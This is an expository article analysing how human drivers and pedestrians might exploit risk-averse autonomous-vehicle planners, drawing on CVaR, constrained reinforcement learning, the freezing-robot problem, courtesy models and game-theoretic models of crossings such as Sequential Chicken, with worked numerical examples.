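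A risk-averse planner can instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst tail of outcomes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, define it for returns, where low numbers are bad:

CVaR = (1/β) ∫₀^β F⁻¹(τ) dτ.

Here β is the fraction of outcomes in the tail, and F⁻¹(τ) is the return that the worst fraction τ of outcomes fall below, so the worst 10% fall below F⁻¹(0.1). Li and colleagues set β to 0.25, so their policy picks the action with the highest average return over its worst 25% of outcomes.

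The same calculation works for costs. Imagine 100 equally likely futures at the junction, with *p* at 2%. The cost of going is 60 seconds in two of them and zero in the rest. The worst 25 futures include those two, so their average cost is 4.8 seconds, which is still less than the 6-second cost of waiting. In general, the worst quarter averages 60*p*/0.25, or 240*p*, as long as *p* is no more than 25%. This average equals the cost of waiting when *p* is 2.5%.

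| Chance that the driver pulls out | Average cost of going | Average of the worst 25% | Risk-neutral car | CVaR car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 s | 4.8 s | goes | goes |
| 5% | 3.0 s | 12.0 s | goes | waits |
| 12% | 7.2 s | 28.8 s | waits | waits |

Suppose the driver approaches the line a little fast, raising the AV's estimate of *p* from 2% to 5%. This stops the CVaR car, but the risk-neutral car would have carried on. The example uses invented numbers to show that such a bluff is possible, and is not evidence of how often drivers try it.

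A lower threshold can make a bluff useless. A driver who raises *p* from 6% to 12% stops the risk-neutral car but gains nothing from the CVaR car, which would have let him out anyway. How much a planner loses to bluffing depends on how many drivers start with *p* just below its threshold, which only traffic data could show.

The threshold in this example is 10% multiplied by β, so a planner that considers only the worst 5% of outcomes would stop at a *p* of 0.5%. According to Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, designers usually fix β or tune it by hand, and some systems adjust it from sensor signals while the robot is moving. Zhang and colleagues reduce this tuning by training a navigating robot on many attitudes to risk, then having it act on the worst case among them. In a car, this would also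 stop people from making the planner more risk-averse by disturbing the sensor signal that sets β, but only because the planner would be conservative all the time.

The estimate of *p* matters as much as β. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes an end-to-end driving system that generates several candidate paths and predicts the outcome of each under several possible futures. It ranks the paths by the mean and CVaR of their outcomes and by how much those outcomes vary between futures. If another driver's intentions are hard to read, the outcomes of any path that crosses his probably vary more, which would push the ranking towards paths that keep clear of him.

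Using only a few futures also makes the estimate of the tail noisy. Suppose a planner drew 20 futures at random for the junction when the true *p* was 2%. About two times in three, none of the 20 would include the driver pulling out, and the planner would estimate the risk as zero. If even one did, the estimate would be at least 5% and a CVaR car would wait. The car would therefore stop about one time in three because of the random draw, even if the driver behaved the same way each time.

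The example gives the AV only two options. A real car could also slow down slightly and see what the driver does, which would make a bluff less rewarding. However, *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that many risk-sensitive methods do not specify how a car should turn a higher risk estimate into a graded response in real time.

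### Putting a limit on average risk

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the usual goal of a high average reward but adds a limit on some separate cost, such as the number of emergency stops:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*,

where *r* is the reward at each step, *c* is the cost, γ is a discount that makes later steps count for less, and *d* is the limit. A common way to train such a policy is to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. The training process raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare, so λ becomes a price on risk.

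How much the AV has to wait to keep risk low depends on how other people drive. Suppose half of the drivers waiting at stop lines are calm and pull out in front of the AV 1% of the time, while the other half are pushy and do so 4% of the time. The designers allow an average of one emergency stop per 100 drivers. If the AV never waits for anyone, it averages 2.5. To wait as little as possible within the limit, it should go past all the calm drivers, which uses half the limit, and a quarter of the pushy ones, which uses the rest. If it chooses that quarter at random, no pushy driver can be sure that it will wait for them.

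Then the calm drivers start pulling out 2% of the time. Going past them now uses up the whole risk limit, so after retraining the AV has to wait for every pushy driver. The calm drivers gain nothing from the change, because the AV still goes past them, while the pushy drivers get guaranteed priority without changing their behaviour. A fleet with a fixed risk limit can therefore become easier to exploit because other drivers elsewhere in the city change how they drive.

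### Pessimism about unfamiliar situations

A planner's estimates are least reliable in situations that it has rarely met. One remedy is to have it act on a lower confidence bound, which scores each action at

average estimate − *k* × standard deviation,

where the average and the standard deviation come from several models trained separately and *k* sets the degree of pessimism. With costs instead of rewards, the planner adds the second term.

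Suppose five models estimate the chance that an ordinary waiting driver will pull out at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3%. Going then costs 1.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 seconds. With *k* at 2, the pessimistic cost is about 2.3 seconds and the AV goes. Another driver is rocking his car back and forth at the line, which was not in any model's training data, and the estimates are 0%, 0%, 1%, 3% and 11%. The average cost is only 1.8 seconds, but the standard deviation is about 2.5, so the pessimistic cost is 6.8 seconds and the AV waits. A driver can therefore stop the AV by behaving oddly, without looking very dangerous, and this is probably easier and safer than driving at it.

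*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) tested the general idea on a small drone and a radio-controlled car. The robots slowed down when their learned model was uncertain, without a hand-written rule for doing so, and were safer than robots that ignored uncertainty. The paper also warns that overly pessimistic estimates would leave a robot "perpetually scared". Its obstacle-avoidance tasks did not include anyone who could benefit from making the robot act more cautiously.

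Conservative Q-learning applies pessimism to a policy that learns entirely from recorded driving. A Q-value is the estimated long-run reward for taking an action in a given state. The danger with recorded data is that the system may assign a high Q-value to an action that no car in the recordings took, and nothing in the data can correct it. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the ordinary prediction error:

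α × average of [log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, recorded action)],

where the sum runs over all available actions *a* and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest Q-value in that state. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes down actions that look too good and pushes up the ones that the recorded cars took.

This is a reasonable way to avoid untested manoeuvres, but it can also preserve a habit of yielding. If a fleet's cars always brake when a driver edges over the line, the recordings contain no example of a car holding its speed in that situation. The method then lowers the estimated value of holding speed, so the next version of the policy brakes too. The fleet therefore never collects data on whether holding speed would have been harmless in most of those cases.

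### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planning ignores probabilities altogether. The designers list what other people might do, and the planner picks the action whose worst result is least bad:

choose *a* to minimise max over *w* in *W* of cost(*a*, *w*),

where *W* is the list. If the list includes the driver pulling out, going could cost 60 seconds and waiting can cost only 6, so the AV always waits. As with a worst-case shield, bluffing gains a driver nothing, because every driver already gets what the successful bluffer got from the CVaR car.

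Many recent designs fall between these extremes. Like robust shields, they plan for the worst distribution close to the recorded one. In *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), a controller for driving and obstacle avoidance, the constraint is

σ/ε + CVaR[−*f*] ≤ 0,

where *f* measures how comfortably the car clears an obstacle, ε is the tail that CVaR averages over and σ allows for errors in the data. If *f* is in metres, the average clearance in the worst ε of cases must be at least σ/ε. With σ at 5 centimetres, a 5% tail requires a clearance of one metre, while a 1% tail requires five. A modest-looking reduction in risk tolerance can thus open a gap big enough for a car to cut into. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) combines the same type of planning with a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty.

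### A comparison at a simulated junction

Li and colleagues compared several of these approaches at a simulated four-way junction without traffic lights. In one test, the AV drove to random destinations in normal traffic. In the other, it had to turn left across dense traffic. They counted a run as frozen if the AV timed out because it made too little progress, and as a violation if it crashed or broke a traffic rule.

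| Policy | Frozen: normal, dense | Violation: normal, dense |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning, average reward | 3.5%, 3.3% | 21.1%, 35.3% |
| Constrained learning with a price on risk | 13.1%, 9.4% | 12.4%, 23.1% |
| CVaR policy without a safety filter | 0.1%, 1.2% | 10.1%, 15.5% |
| Fixed safety filter | 86.2%, 88.1% | 4.6%, 3.4% |
| CVaR policy with an adjustable filter | 3.2%, 5.8% | 4.5%, 7.9% |

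The CVaR policy without a filter hardly ever froze. Li and colleagues gave the car 50 points for reaching its destination, took away 50 for a collision and subtracted more the further it was from its goal. The risk-averse policy therefore had to avoid getting stuck as well as crashing. A risk-averse planner whose score counts only crashes does not have this reason to keep moving.

The fixed filter prevented most violations mainly by keeping the car almost still. Li and colleagues call this a "conservative deadlock" and add that such a car collects too little varied experience to learn from. Part of the freezing was therefore a training failure and might not occur if engineers added the same filter to a policy that already drove well. Violation rates of 3% to 35% are far too high for any real road, so the results are useful only for comparing methods.

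The adjustable filter loosens when five separately trained models agree about the worst outcomes and those outcomes vary little, and it tightens sharply when uncertainty is unusually high. In one run, three crashed vehicles blocked the junction. Uncertainty jumped, and the car sensibly braked, crept round the wreckage and let a turning car go first. The car might be just as cautious around a driver who behaved strangely enough, but the study doesn't show whether it would, because the other cars were scripted to yield according to the rules of priority.

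### The freezing robot problem

Freezing is an old problem for robots that move among people. Once a scene becomes complicated enough, every path looks too risky, and the robot stops or swerves needlessly. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named the problem in 2010, and Trautman analysed it in detail in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013).

Growing uncertainty can leave a cautious robot with no acceptable path. The robot predicts where each person will be by projecting their movement forward, and without new observations the possible error grows at every step. Suppose two people five metres apart are walking towards a robot, and its estimate of each one's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. One second ahead, the regions that contain each person with 95% probability are about 3.8 metres apart. Five seconds ahead, each region extends 2.9 metres to either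 side, so the two overlap. A robot that refuses to enter either region then has no way through, although the two people may well keep walking in straight lines.

Some engineers therefore built more accurate models of individual movement, or capped the uncertainty because the robot would soon observe everybody again and replan. Trautman agrees that these approaches work in sparse crowds. He argues that they can't solve the problem in general, because a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's path exactly. With the paths fixed, how good the robot's best route is depends only on the space they leave free. Each additional person takes up more of that space, until no acceptable route remains. Uncertainty about the paths can only make the best route worse.

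He gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. The robot has to go all the way round them, even if they would gladly have let it through. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way. An AV faces the same problem when merging into dense traffic. If the gaps are eight metres long and the car needs twelve, it will stay on the slip road even if it perfectly predicts how the other cars would drive if they kept going steadily, whereas human drivers can merge because another driver makes room for them.

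The argument depends on the people's paths staying the same whatever the robot does. Trautman's remedy is to drop that assumption and predict everyone's movement jointly, with the robot as one of the group. He starts from separate predictions for each person and the robot, and multiplies them by an interaction term that makes close encounters unlikely. For two of them at a distance *d*, this term is

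1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²),

where *h* sets how far the effect reaches. With α at 0.99, it falls to 0.01 if the two would be in the same place and rises to about 0.87 when they are 2*h* apart. The robot then follows its own part in the most probable joint outcome. In that outcome each person moves over a little and so does the robot.

Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy periods. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the full version of his method performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is evidence that giving way too readily can itself be a hazard.

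Expecting cooperation only partly protects a robot from people who want to take advantage of it. It works with people who would have made room anyway, who are probably the great majority. Trautman rejects the stronger assumption that people will always give way, which he says would produce an "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous robot. If somebody keeps walking straight at his robot, the evidence eventually outweighs the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes round. A stubborn person can therefore still make the robot yield, but has to hold course longer than if it did not expect cooperation. A car can take less risk with this approach, because misjudging one driver at 50 km/h is much worse than a minor bump from a robot.

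### Counting on influence

Some planners go further and choose actions for their effect on other drivers. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) describe the usual calculation in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*. For each plan it considers, the AV works out the human driver's best response, then picks the plan that scores best on its own objective given that response. At the junction, the AV might hold its speed because it calculates that the driver will then stay put. Sun and colleagues say that cars planned this way have begun to cut people off and to inch forward at junctions to go first.

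This should reduce exploitation by drivers who respond as the model expects. However, the calculation assumes that the human only reacts to the AV, whereas a driver who exploits an AV tries to influence it. If he edges out and shows no sign of stopping, the AV's best plan is to brake, and he may know that. Game theory can be used to analyze which of them should commit first.

Sun and colleagues wanted to make such cars less selfish, so they added a courtesy term:

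AV's total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's baseline cost).

The AV receives a penalty for leaving the driver worse off than some baseline, but no reward for making him better off. The weight λ here measures courtesy and is unrelated to the weight on risk above. The choice of baseline matters a lot, and Sun and colleagues tried three: what the driver could have achieved if the AV had not been there, if it had done everything possible to help him, and if it had just carried on as before.

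In one simulation, a human driver turned right into the path of an AV that was going straight on. The courteous AV slowed down and let the driver go first with either of the first two baselines, but went first with the third. Suppose yielding delays the AV by 4 seconds, and holding its speed delays the driver by 5. If the baseline is an empty road, holding speed incurs a penalty of 5λ, so the AV yields whenever λ is above 0.8. If the baseline is the AV carrying on, the driver would have lost those 5 seconds anyway, so the penalty is zero and the AV has no reason to yield.

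The first two baselines give other road users more to exploit, because they treat any delay to the driver as the AV's fault, even when the AV has right of way. Sun and colleagues also assume that the AV knows the driver's costs. In practice the AV would have to infer them from his driving, and a driver who acts impatient would seem to be hurt more by a delay. If the AV counts each second of his delay double, it yields once λ exceeds 0.4.

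The third baseline looks much safer, but it has a weakness once the AV has started to brake, because "carrying on as before" then means continuing to brake. If the AV releases the brake and takes back its priority, it leaves the other driver worse off than under that baseline and incurs a penalty. So a driver who can make the AV brake briefly moves the baseline in his favour. A baseline tied to right of way would avoid this, though it would have to handle junctions where priority is unclear.

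Human drivers are courteous too. Sun and colleagues fitted a model of drivers' preferences to 100 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway and tested it on another 53. Including the courtesy term brought the predicted paths closer to the real ones. An AV with a human level of courtesy might therefore be no easier to exploit than a considerate human. However, the model describes drivers changing lane, and the data don't show how the drivers behind would have treated someone forcing his way in. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might set courtesy above the human level, particularly when a car has no passengers. Empty robotaxis are easy to recognise, so other road users could learn to exploit them.

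A courteous AV can speed up instead of yielding. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measures courtesy by how little the AV's presence changes the probabilities of the other driver's actions. In simulation, an AV joined a roundabout under three policies: selfish, courteous, and one that aimed only to make the other car's behaviour easier to predict. The courteous AV sped up to get out of the way when it was ahead, and braked only when it was behind.

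The courteous policy kept the cars 10.3 metres apart on average, compared with 8.7 for the selfish one, and settled each encounter in 4.4 seconds instead of 4.6. Timing stopped when either car passed the point where their paths crossed, so the AV itself did not necessarily get through sooner. The policy designed to make the encounter more predictable was the most dangerous, with an average distance of 5.7 metres, because the AV slowed down to block the other car or sped up to chase it. Avoiding uncertainty makes a car timid if its planner can only react to people, but can make it aggressive if the planner accounts for its influence on them. The simulated driver in these tests knew the AV's plan and adapted to it, so it couldn't have exploited any of the three policies.

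### Handling an aggressive follower

An AV can also try to calm an aggressive driver behind it. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Chari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the barrier functions used in shields to this problem. Here the "safe" set is the behaviour desired of the other driver, such as a longer following distance, a lower speed and gentler acceleration. The controller calculates how that driver's acceleration depends on the AV's movements, then chooses accelerations for the AV that gradually bring the driver's behaviour into the set.

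They tested it in simulation on a single lane, with the AV between a steady car in front and a tailgater behind. In 100 trials of 60 seconds each, the tailgater's average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which tends to be higher among aggressive drivers) was lower than when the AV drove normally. They report this difference as significant at *p* < 0.01, but their test statistic of 2.37 reaches that level only on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.02.

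If real drivers responded like this, the method would reduce exploitation, since tailgating an AV would no longer make it hurry or move aside. But the tailgater was simulated with a standard car-following formula plus some random noise, and the controller knew the formula's parameters. Under that formula, the following car always keeps its distance eventually, and the formula doesn't model anger. A real driver might overtake, flash his lights or follow even more closely. Chari and colleagues also didn't report how much time the AV lost. A controller like this might also give people a new way to interfere with an AV, because the AV changes its speed in response to how the car behind is driving.

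## Game theory: when yielding invites others to push in

A pedestrian decides whether to step out in front of an AV based on what he expects it to do, and the AV acts on what its planner predicts he will do. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other like this. The game researchers most often apply to AVs is chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

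### Crosswalk chicken

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied the game to a crossing, where a pedestrian can walk or wait and a car can carry on or yield. He summarised the argument in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016). On most streets, he says, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have right of way, because they have far more to lose and any driver might be drunk or inattentive. Hardly any drivers want to hit somebody, so pedestrians wait because of the few dangerous ones.

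An AV removes that threat. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian in the model yields to a human driver but crosses in front of an AV and wins. In a passage quoted by The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), Millard-Ball writes that the trip would resemble, for the AV's passengers, driving through "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

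The prediction assumes that the AV notices the pedestrian, obeys the law and has enough room to stop, and that the pedestrian knows all of this. It also assumes that the pedestrian can recognise an AV, or that human drivers are rare enough to ignore. Millard-Ball concedes this last condition in TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*.

### When pushing in pays

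A short calculation captures the pedestrian's side of the game. Let waiting cost him *t* seconds, and let a collision be as bad for him as losing *C* seconds. If the car fails to yield with probability *q*, stepping out has an expected cost of *qC*. Pushing in therefore pays only while

*q* < *t*/*C*.

If *t* is 5, the limit is 0.05% (one car in 2,000) when *C* is 10,000 and 5% (one car in 20) when *C* is 100. An AV that always yields has a *q* of zero, so pushing in is worthwhile even if it saves only half a second.

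Both values of *C* are low for a serious injury. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, note that a crash is usually millions of times worse than losing a second of commuting. If *C* is 5 million seconds, the limit is one in a million, so a pedestrian who suspected even a very rare sensor fault would wait. Because a real AV sometimes fails, it may have some protection that the ideal one lacks, but it loses this protection as people come to trust it.

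Speed also affects how bad a collision would be. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) cites World Health Organization figures that a person hit by a car has about a 10% risk of death at 30 km/h, 50% at 45 km/h and over 99% at 70 km/h. An AV that slows down near a crossing lowers *C*, which raises the limit and makes pushing in more attractive.

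### Three futures for city streets

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball imagines. In the first, pedestrians take over city centres, cars drop their passengers at the edge, and more people walk. In the second, governments respond with fences, stricter jaywalking enforcement and rules that make pedestrians who break the law liable for crashes. In the third, people keep driving themselves, because human drivers still win the game of chicken and AV passengers lose too much time.

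Millard-Ball told The Register that in the first future, AVs would still be viable in cities but slower, and pedestrians would have a better time. The pedestrians' gain would partly offset the passengers' loss, and a city might welcome that trade-off. He is more worried about AVs exploiting each other. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, he suggests that a manufacturer could program its cars to cut in front of other makes but not its own.

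A fine is the easiest legal response to add to the condition. If a pedestrian who pushes in pays a fine worth *F* seconds with probability *f*, pushing in is worthwhile only while *qC* + *fF* is below *t*. If the AV always yields, a fine worth an hour of the pedestrian's time deters him from pushing in to save 5 seconds, provided police catch more than one offender in 720. Shifting liability to the pedestrian deters him much less, because an AV that always stops causes no injury that anyone could be liable for. The shift could still have an indirect effect if developers responded by making their cars less cautious.

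### The cyclist at the zebra crossing

Michieli and Badia studied a similar game in which a cyclist reaches a zebra crossing as a vehicle approaches. The cyclist can yield, get off and walk across, or cycle across, though the rules give him priority only on foot. The vehicle can go or stop, and both choose at the same time. The cyclist can tell an AV from a human-driven vehicle.

The cyclist scores 20 points for cycling across while the AV stops and 15 for walking across. He loses 500 points if he is hit on the bicycle and 400 if he is hit on foot. The AV loses 300 points for hitting him on the bicycle and 500 for hitting him on foot.

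With these scores, stopping is the AV's strictly dominant choice, meaning that it scores higher than going, whatever the cyclist does. The cyclist knows this, so he cycles. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. However, Michieli and Badia build much of this result into the scores. Their AV gets 10 points for stopping in front of a waiting cyclist, which is more than it gets for driving past him. A planner that gave any weight to its passengers' time would reverse those two scores. Stopping would then no longer be dominant, although an AV that predicted the cyclist would ride out would still stop.

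Against a human driver, the game has three equilibria. In the first, the cyclist yields and the driver goes, and in the second, the cyclist rides and the driver stops. In the third, both choose at random. The driver goes 7 times in 261 (2.7%) and the cyclist rides 14 times in 221 (6.3%), so they collide about once in 590 encounters. The 2.7% is the same kind of limit as *t*/*C*. Compared with yielding, the cyclist gains 14 points by riding if the driver stops and loses 508 if the driver goes, so riding and yielding are equally good for him when the driver goes 14 times in 522, or 2.7% of the time.

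Michieli and Badia then add a fine of 15 points for crossing and find that the only equilibrium is for the cyclist to yield and the AV to go. The fine isn't what changes the cyclist's choice, though, because they also raise his score for yielding. These are his scores when the AV stops:

| Cyclist's choice | Original game | Original game with the fine alone | Their revised game |
|---|---|---|---|
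| Yields | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Walks across | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycles across | 20 | 5 | 5 |

With the fine alone, cycling is still the cyclist's best choice. The revised game also gives the AV 10 points for driving past a waiting cyclist and only 4 for stopping. It therefore assumes that cyclists value obeying the rule and that AVs use their priority, and a city can't create either condition just by issuing tickets.

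In a second model by Michieli and Badia, a pedestrian decides whether to jaywalk across a single lane, which takes him about 2.7 seconds. He crosses if he can get clear before the car reaches him, assuming it brakes. Simulated pedestrians crossed more often in front of AVs, but the AVs averaged 30 km/h and the human drivers 50 km/h. At those speeds, he needs a gap of at least 13 metres or so in front of an AV and about 35 metres in front of a human driver. If the human driver were also doing 30 km/h, he would need about 21 metres, so speed accounts for two thirds of the difference and the AV's faster reactions for one third.

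### Sequential Chicken

Real encounters last several seconds, during which each side watches the other. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) therefore models an encounter as a series of small games of chicken, called Sequential Chicken. A car Y and a pedestrian X approach the point where their paths cross. The model divides both paths into squares, and the state (*y*, *x*) records how many squares each has left. Each turn, both simultaneously choose slow (one square) or fast (two squares).

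If the pedestrian and the vehicle arrive at or next to the crossing point at the same time, each receives a crash penalty. Otherwise, each is penalized only for the time it takes. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) measure both penalties in seconds, as in the *t*/*C* condition.

Each pair of speeds leads to a new state, so the expected result in the current state, *v*(*y*, *x*), is the equilibrium result of this game:

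| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−2) |
| **Car fast** | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−2) |

The computer works backwards from the final states, as it does for a shield, but it assumes the other road user will pursue their own interests rather than do their worst.

In the solution, each side yields with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. A simplified version shows why. Two evenly matched road users are on course to meet, and each turn both either hold or yield. Yielding costs a second. If only one yields, the encounter is settled. If both do the same thing, they are still level but one turn closer, and if they are level after the last turn they crash, which costs each of them 100 seconds. Let *L* be a player's expected loss if the two are still level after this turn, and *p* the probability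 that the other yields. Holding then costs (1 − *p*)*L* and yielding costs 1 + *pL*. The two are equal when

*p* = ½ − 1/(2*L*).

| Turns left | Chance that each yields this turn | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 1.1 s |
| 7 | 30% | 1.8 s |
| 5 | 43% | 4.1 s |
| 3 | 48% | 13.4 s |
| 1 | 49.5% | 50.5 s |

With ten turns left, staying level with the other player carries little risk because there is plenty of time to settle who yields, so neither hurries to give up a second. On the last turn, losing a second hardly matters. The players only need to do different things, and two identical players who can't communicate can do little better than toss a coin. Camara and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two pushy ones.

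In this simplified game, about one encounter in 240 ends in a crash. Fox and colleagues likewise find that the best strategies must include some chance of a collision. Their result applies when position is the only signal of intent, and they suggest that other signals could reduce the risk. The players also can't stop completely, which keeps the game finite. A real AV can nearly always stop in the last few metres, so it doesn't have to leave the outcome to chance. The modellers reply that if it always stops, pedestrians learn to rely on it.

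A credible threat may help the AV very little in a single encounter. In the simplified game, an AV that always yields loses one second, while an AV that plays the equilibrium loses only 0.7 seconds to delays but another 0.4, on average, to crashes. The threat helps more when pedestrians arrive in a steady stream, because an AV that wins half its encounters gets through after two on average. According to *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022), AVs that always yield would make no progress in busy areas if every pedestrian played optimally.

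The model is less clear about what happens when one side is stronger. Soni and Fox report that in an extended version, a car facing a weaker pedestrian becomes less likely to yield, while the pedestrian's chance of yielding stays the same. But the *t*/*C* condition implies that the car yields more often at equilibrium to a pedestrian with more to lose, because a higher *C* means that a smaller threat is enough to make the pedestrian indifferent between crossing and waiting. Engineers would need to know which prediction fits real pedestrians before using such a model to control a car.

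### Should a car ever refuse to yield?

A company that programmed its cars to refuse to stop one time in 2,000 would have decided in advance to hit people, whereas a human driver who fails to stop has usually made a mistake. Pedestrians who knew about the threat would wait, so in theory it might never have to be carried out, but some of the people who step into the road are small children, are drunk, or haven't seen the car. If they account for one encounter in 100, the policy causes a collision in one encounter in 200,000. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would then hit somebody every two days on average, and most of the victims would be people the threat could not have deterred.

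Such a refusal would also break Mobileye's right-of-way rule. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, points out that evidence of an AV seeing a pedestrian and still hitting him would cause enormous legal problems for the industry. If a car were programmed not to yield, its software would provide that evidence.

In *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, the modellers Camara and Fox accept the ethical objection and call deliberate crashes an "undesirable and unethical solution". They reply that the equations also work with milder penalties if the car imposes them more often. They mention penalties such as horns and jets of water, but chose to explore having the car invade the pedestrian's personal space.

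The *t*/*C* condition gives how often a milder penalty must be applied. To deter a pedestrian from pushing in to save 5 seconds, a penalty he considers as bad as losing 10 seconds must follow at least half the time. A penalty he considers only as bad as losing 3 seconds can't deter him even if it is applied every time. The proposal therefore depends on how much people dislike having a car come close.

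Camara and Fox start from the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones of personal distance: intimate up to 0.45 metres, personal up to 1.2, social up to 3.6 and public beyond that. They then calculate three physical zones around a pedestrian. In the crash zone, neither party can prevent a collision. It extends to

*vr* + *v*²/(2*μg*),

where *v* is the car's speed, *r* its reaction time, *μ* the grip of its tyres and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. In the escape zone, which begins at

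*vs* + *wv*/*u*,

the pedestrian can get clear without help. Here *s* is his reaction time, *u* his walking speed and *w* the car's width. Between the two is the trust zone, where he is safe only if the car brakes.

For a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at 18 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the crash zone extends to 2.8 metres. If the pedestrian takes one second to react and walks at 1.4 metres per second, the escape zone begins at 11.4 metres. The car could unsettle the pedestrian by driving partway into the trust zone between the two before braking.

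When the car moves at walking speed, the model reproduces the size of Hall's social zone to within 4%. This supports the idea that personal distance is related to physical trust, but it doesn't show that discomfort makes people give way. Using discomfort safely is also difficult, because with the same brakes, a car 1.2 metres from someone can stop in time only if it is going no faster than about 10 km/h. Regular pedestrians may get used to a car that comes close and always stops, while the discomfort is worst for nervous pedestrians, who wouldn't have pushed in anyway. Soni and Fox have since tried Sequential Chicken on a real, very slow vehicle.

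### Recognising the car and learning its habits

The Drive mentions Volvo's plan to leave its test fleet unmarked so that pedestrians could not pick out the AVs. If AVs always yield, human drivers fail to yield 1% of the time, and pedestrians accept at most a 0.05% risk that a car won't yield, they will step out in front of an unmarked car only when at least 95% of cars are AVs. Until then, the risk that the driver is a careless human deters them. It doesn't deter them from stepping out in front of a robotaxi with sensors on its roof, because they can see that it is an AV.

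The pedestrian must both recognise the car and believe that it yields. To be 95% confident from his own experience that *q*, the chance that an AV fails to yield, is below 0.05%, he would have to see about 6,000 AVs yield without a failure. At ten a day, that would take more than a year and a half. For a limit of 5%, about 60 would be enough. He will probably hear about it much sooner from friends, videos or the company's safety claims.

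Fox and colleagues' model leaves out past encounters, so nobody in it acquires a reputation. Human drivers hardly acquire one either, since a pedestrian rarely meets the same stranger twice. But a pedestrian who meets one robotaxi learns about every car running the same software, so pushing in successfully once can encourage him to do it to the whole fleet. The company also has a reason, which no individual driver has, to accept a loss in one encounter if it makes people more careful later. The retaliating car in Cooper and colleagues' bridge experiment applied this idea.

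Local customs also affect whether pedestrians cross or wait. Scientific American explains that where pedestrians normally wait, drivers don't expect anybody to step out, so crossing is riskier. The article argues that such customs will become irrelevant once cars always yield. This probably goes too far, because people also wait out of habit or courtesy, and Millard-Ball himself told The Register that some would let AVs through. But at a busy crossing, one person stepping out is enough to stop an AV. If ten people are waiting and each has a 10% chance of stepping out, the AV has to stop 65% of the time.

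At many crossings, pedestrians have the legal right to step out, but human drivers often deny them that right by not slowing down. An AV that stops is respecting the right, so by the standard used for the driver at the stop sign, the pedestrian isn't exploiting the AV, even though its passengers lose time. Millard-Ball's prediction therefore covers both pedestrians who take priority that belongs to the AV and pedestrians who regain priority that drivers had taken from them. Counting interrupted trips can't separate the two.

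### Careless drivers and moral hazard

Some road users rely on an AV's caution without trying to win priority. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears part of the risk, as when an insured owner stops locking his bicycle. Similarly, a driver at a stop sign may look less carefully if he expects approaching AVs to avoid him.

Suppose a careful look takes the driver two seconds and reduces his chance of pulling out dangerously from 1% to 0.1%. A human driver on the main road avoids half of the crashes that would result, and an AV avoids 99%. For the driver pulling out, a crash is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds.

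| Approaching car | Expected cost if he looks | Expected cost if he doesn't | Crash risk given his better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 7.0 s | 50.0 s | 0.05% |
| AV | 2.1 s | 1.0 s | 0.01% |

In this example, the driver pulling out at the junction looks for the human-driven car but not for the AV. The junction is still five times safer with the AV than with the human-driven car, but it would be fifty times safer if he kept looking. Because he doesn't look, the AV also has to deal with ten times as many dangerous pull-outs, and its passengers feel the braking. The greater danger is that he stops looking for human-driven cars too, which would raise his risk of a crash with one from 0.05% to 0.5%.

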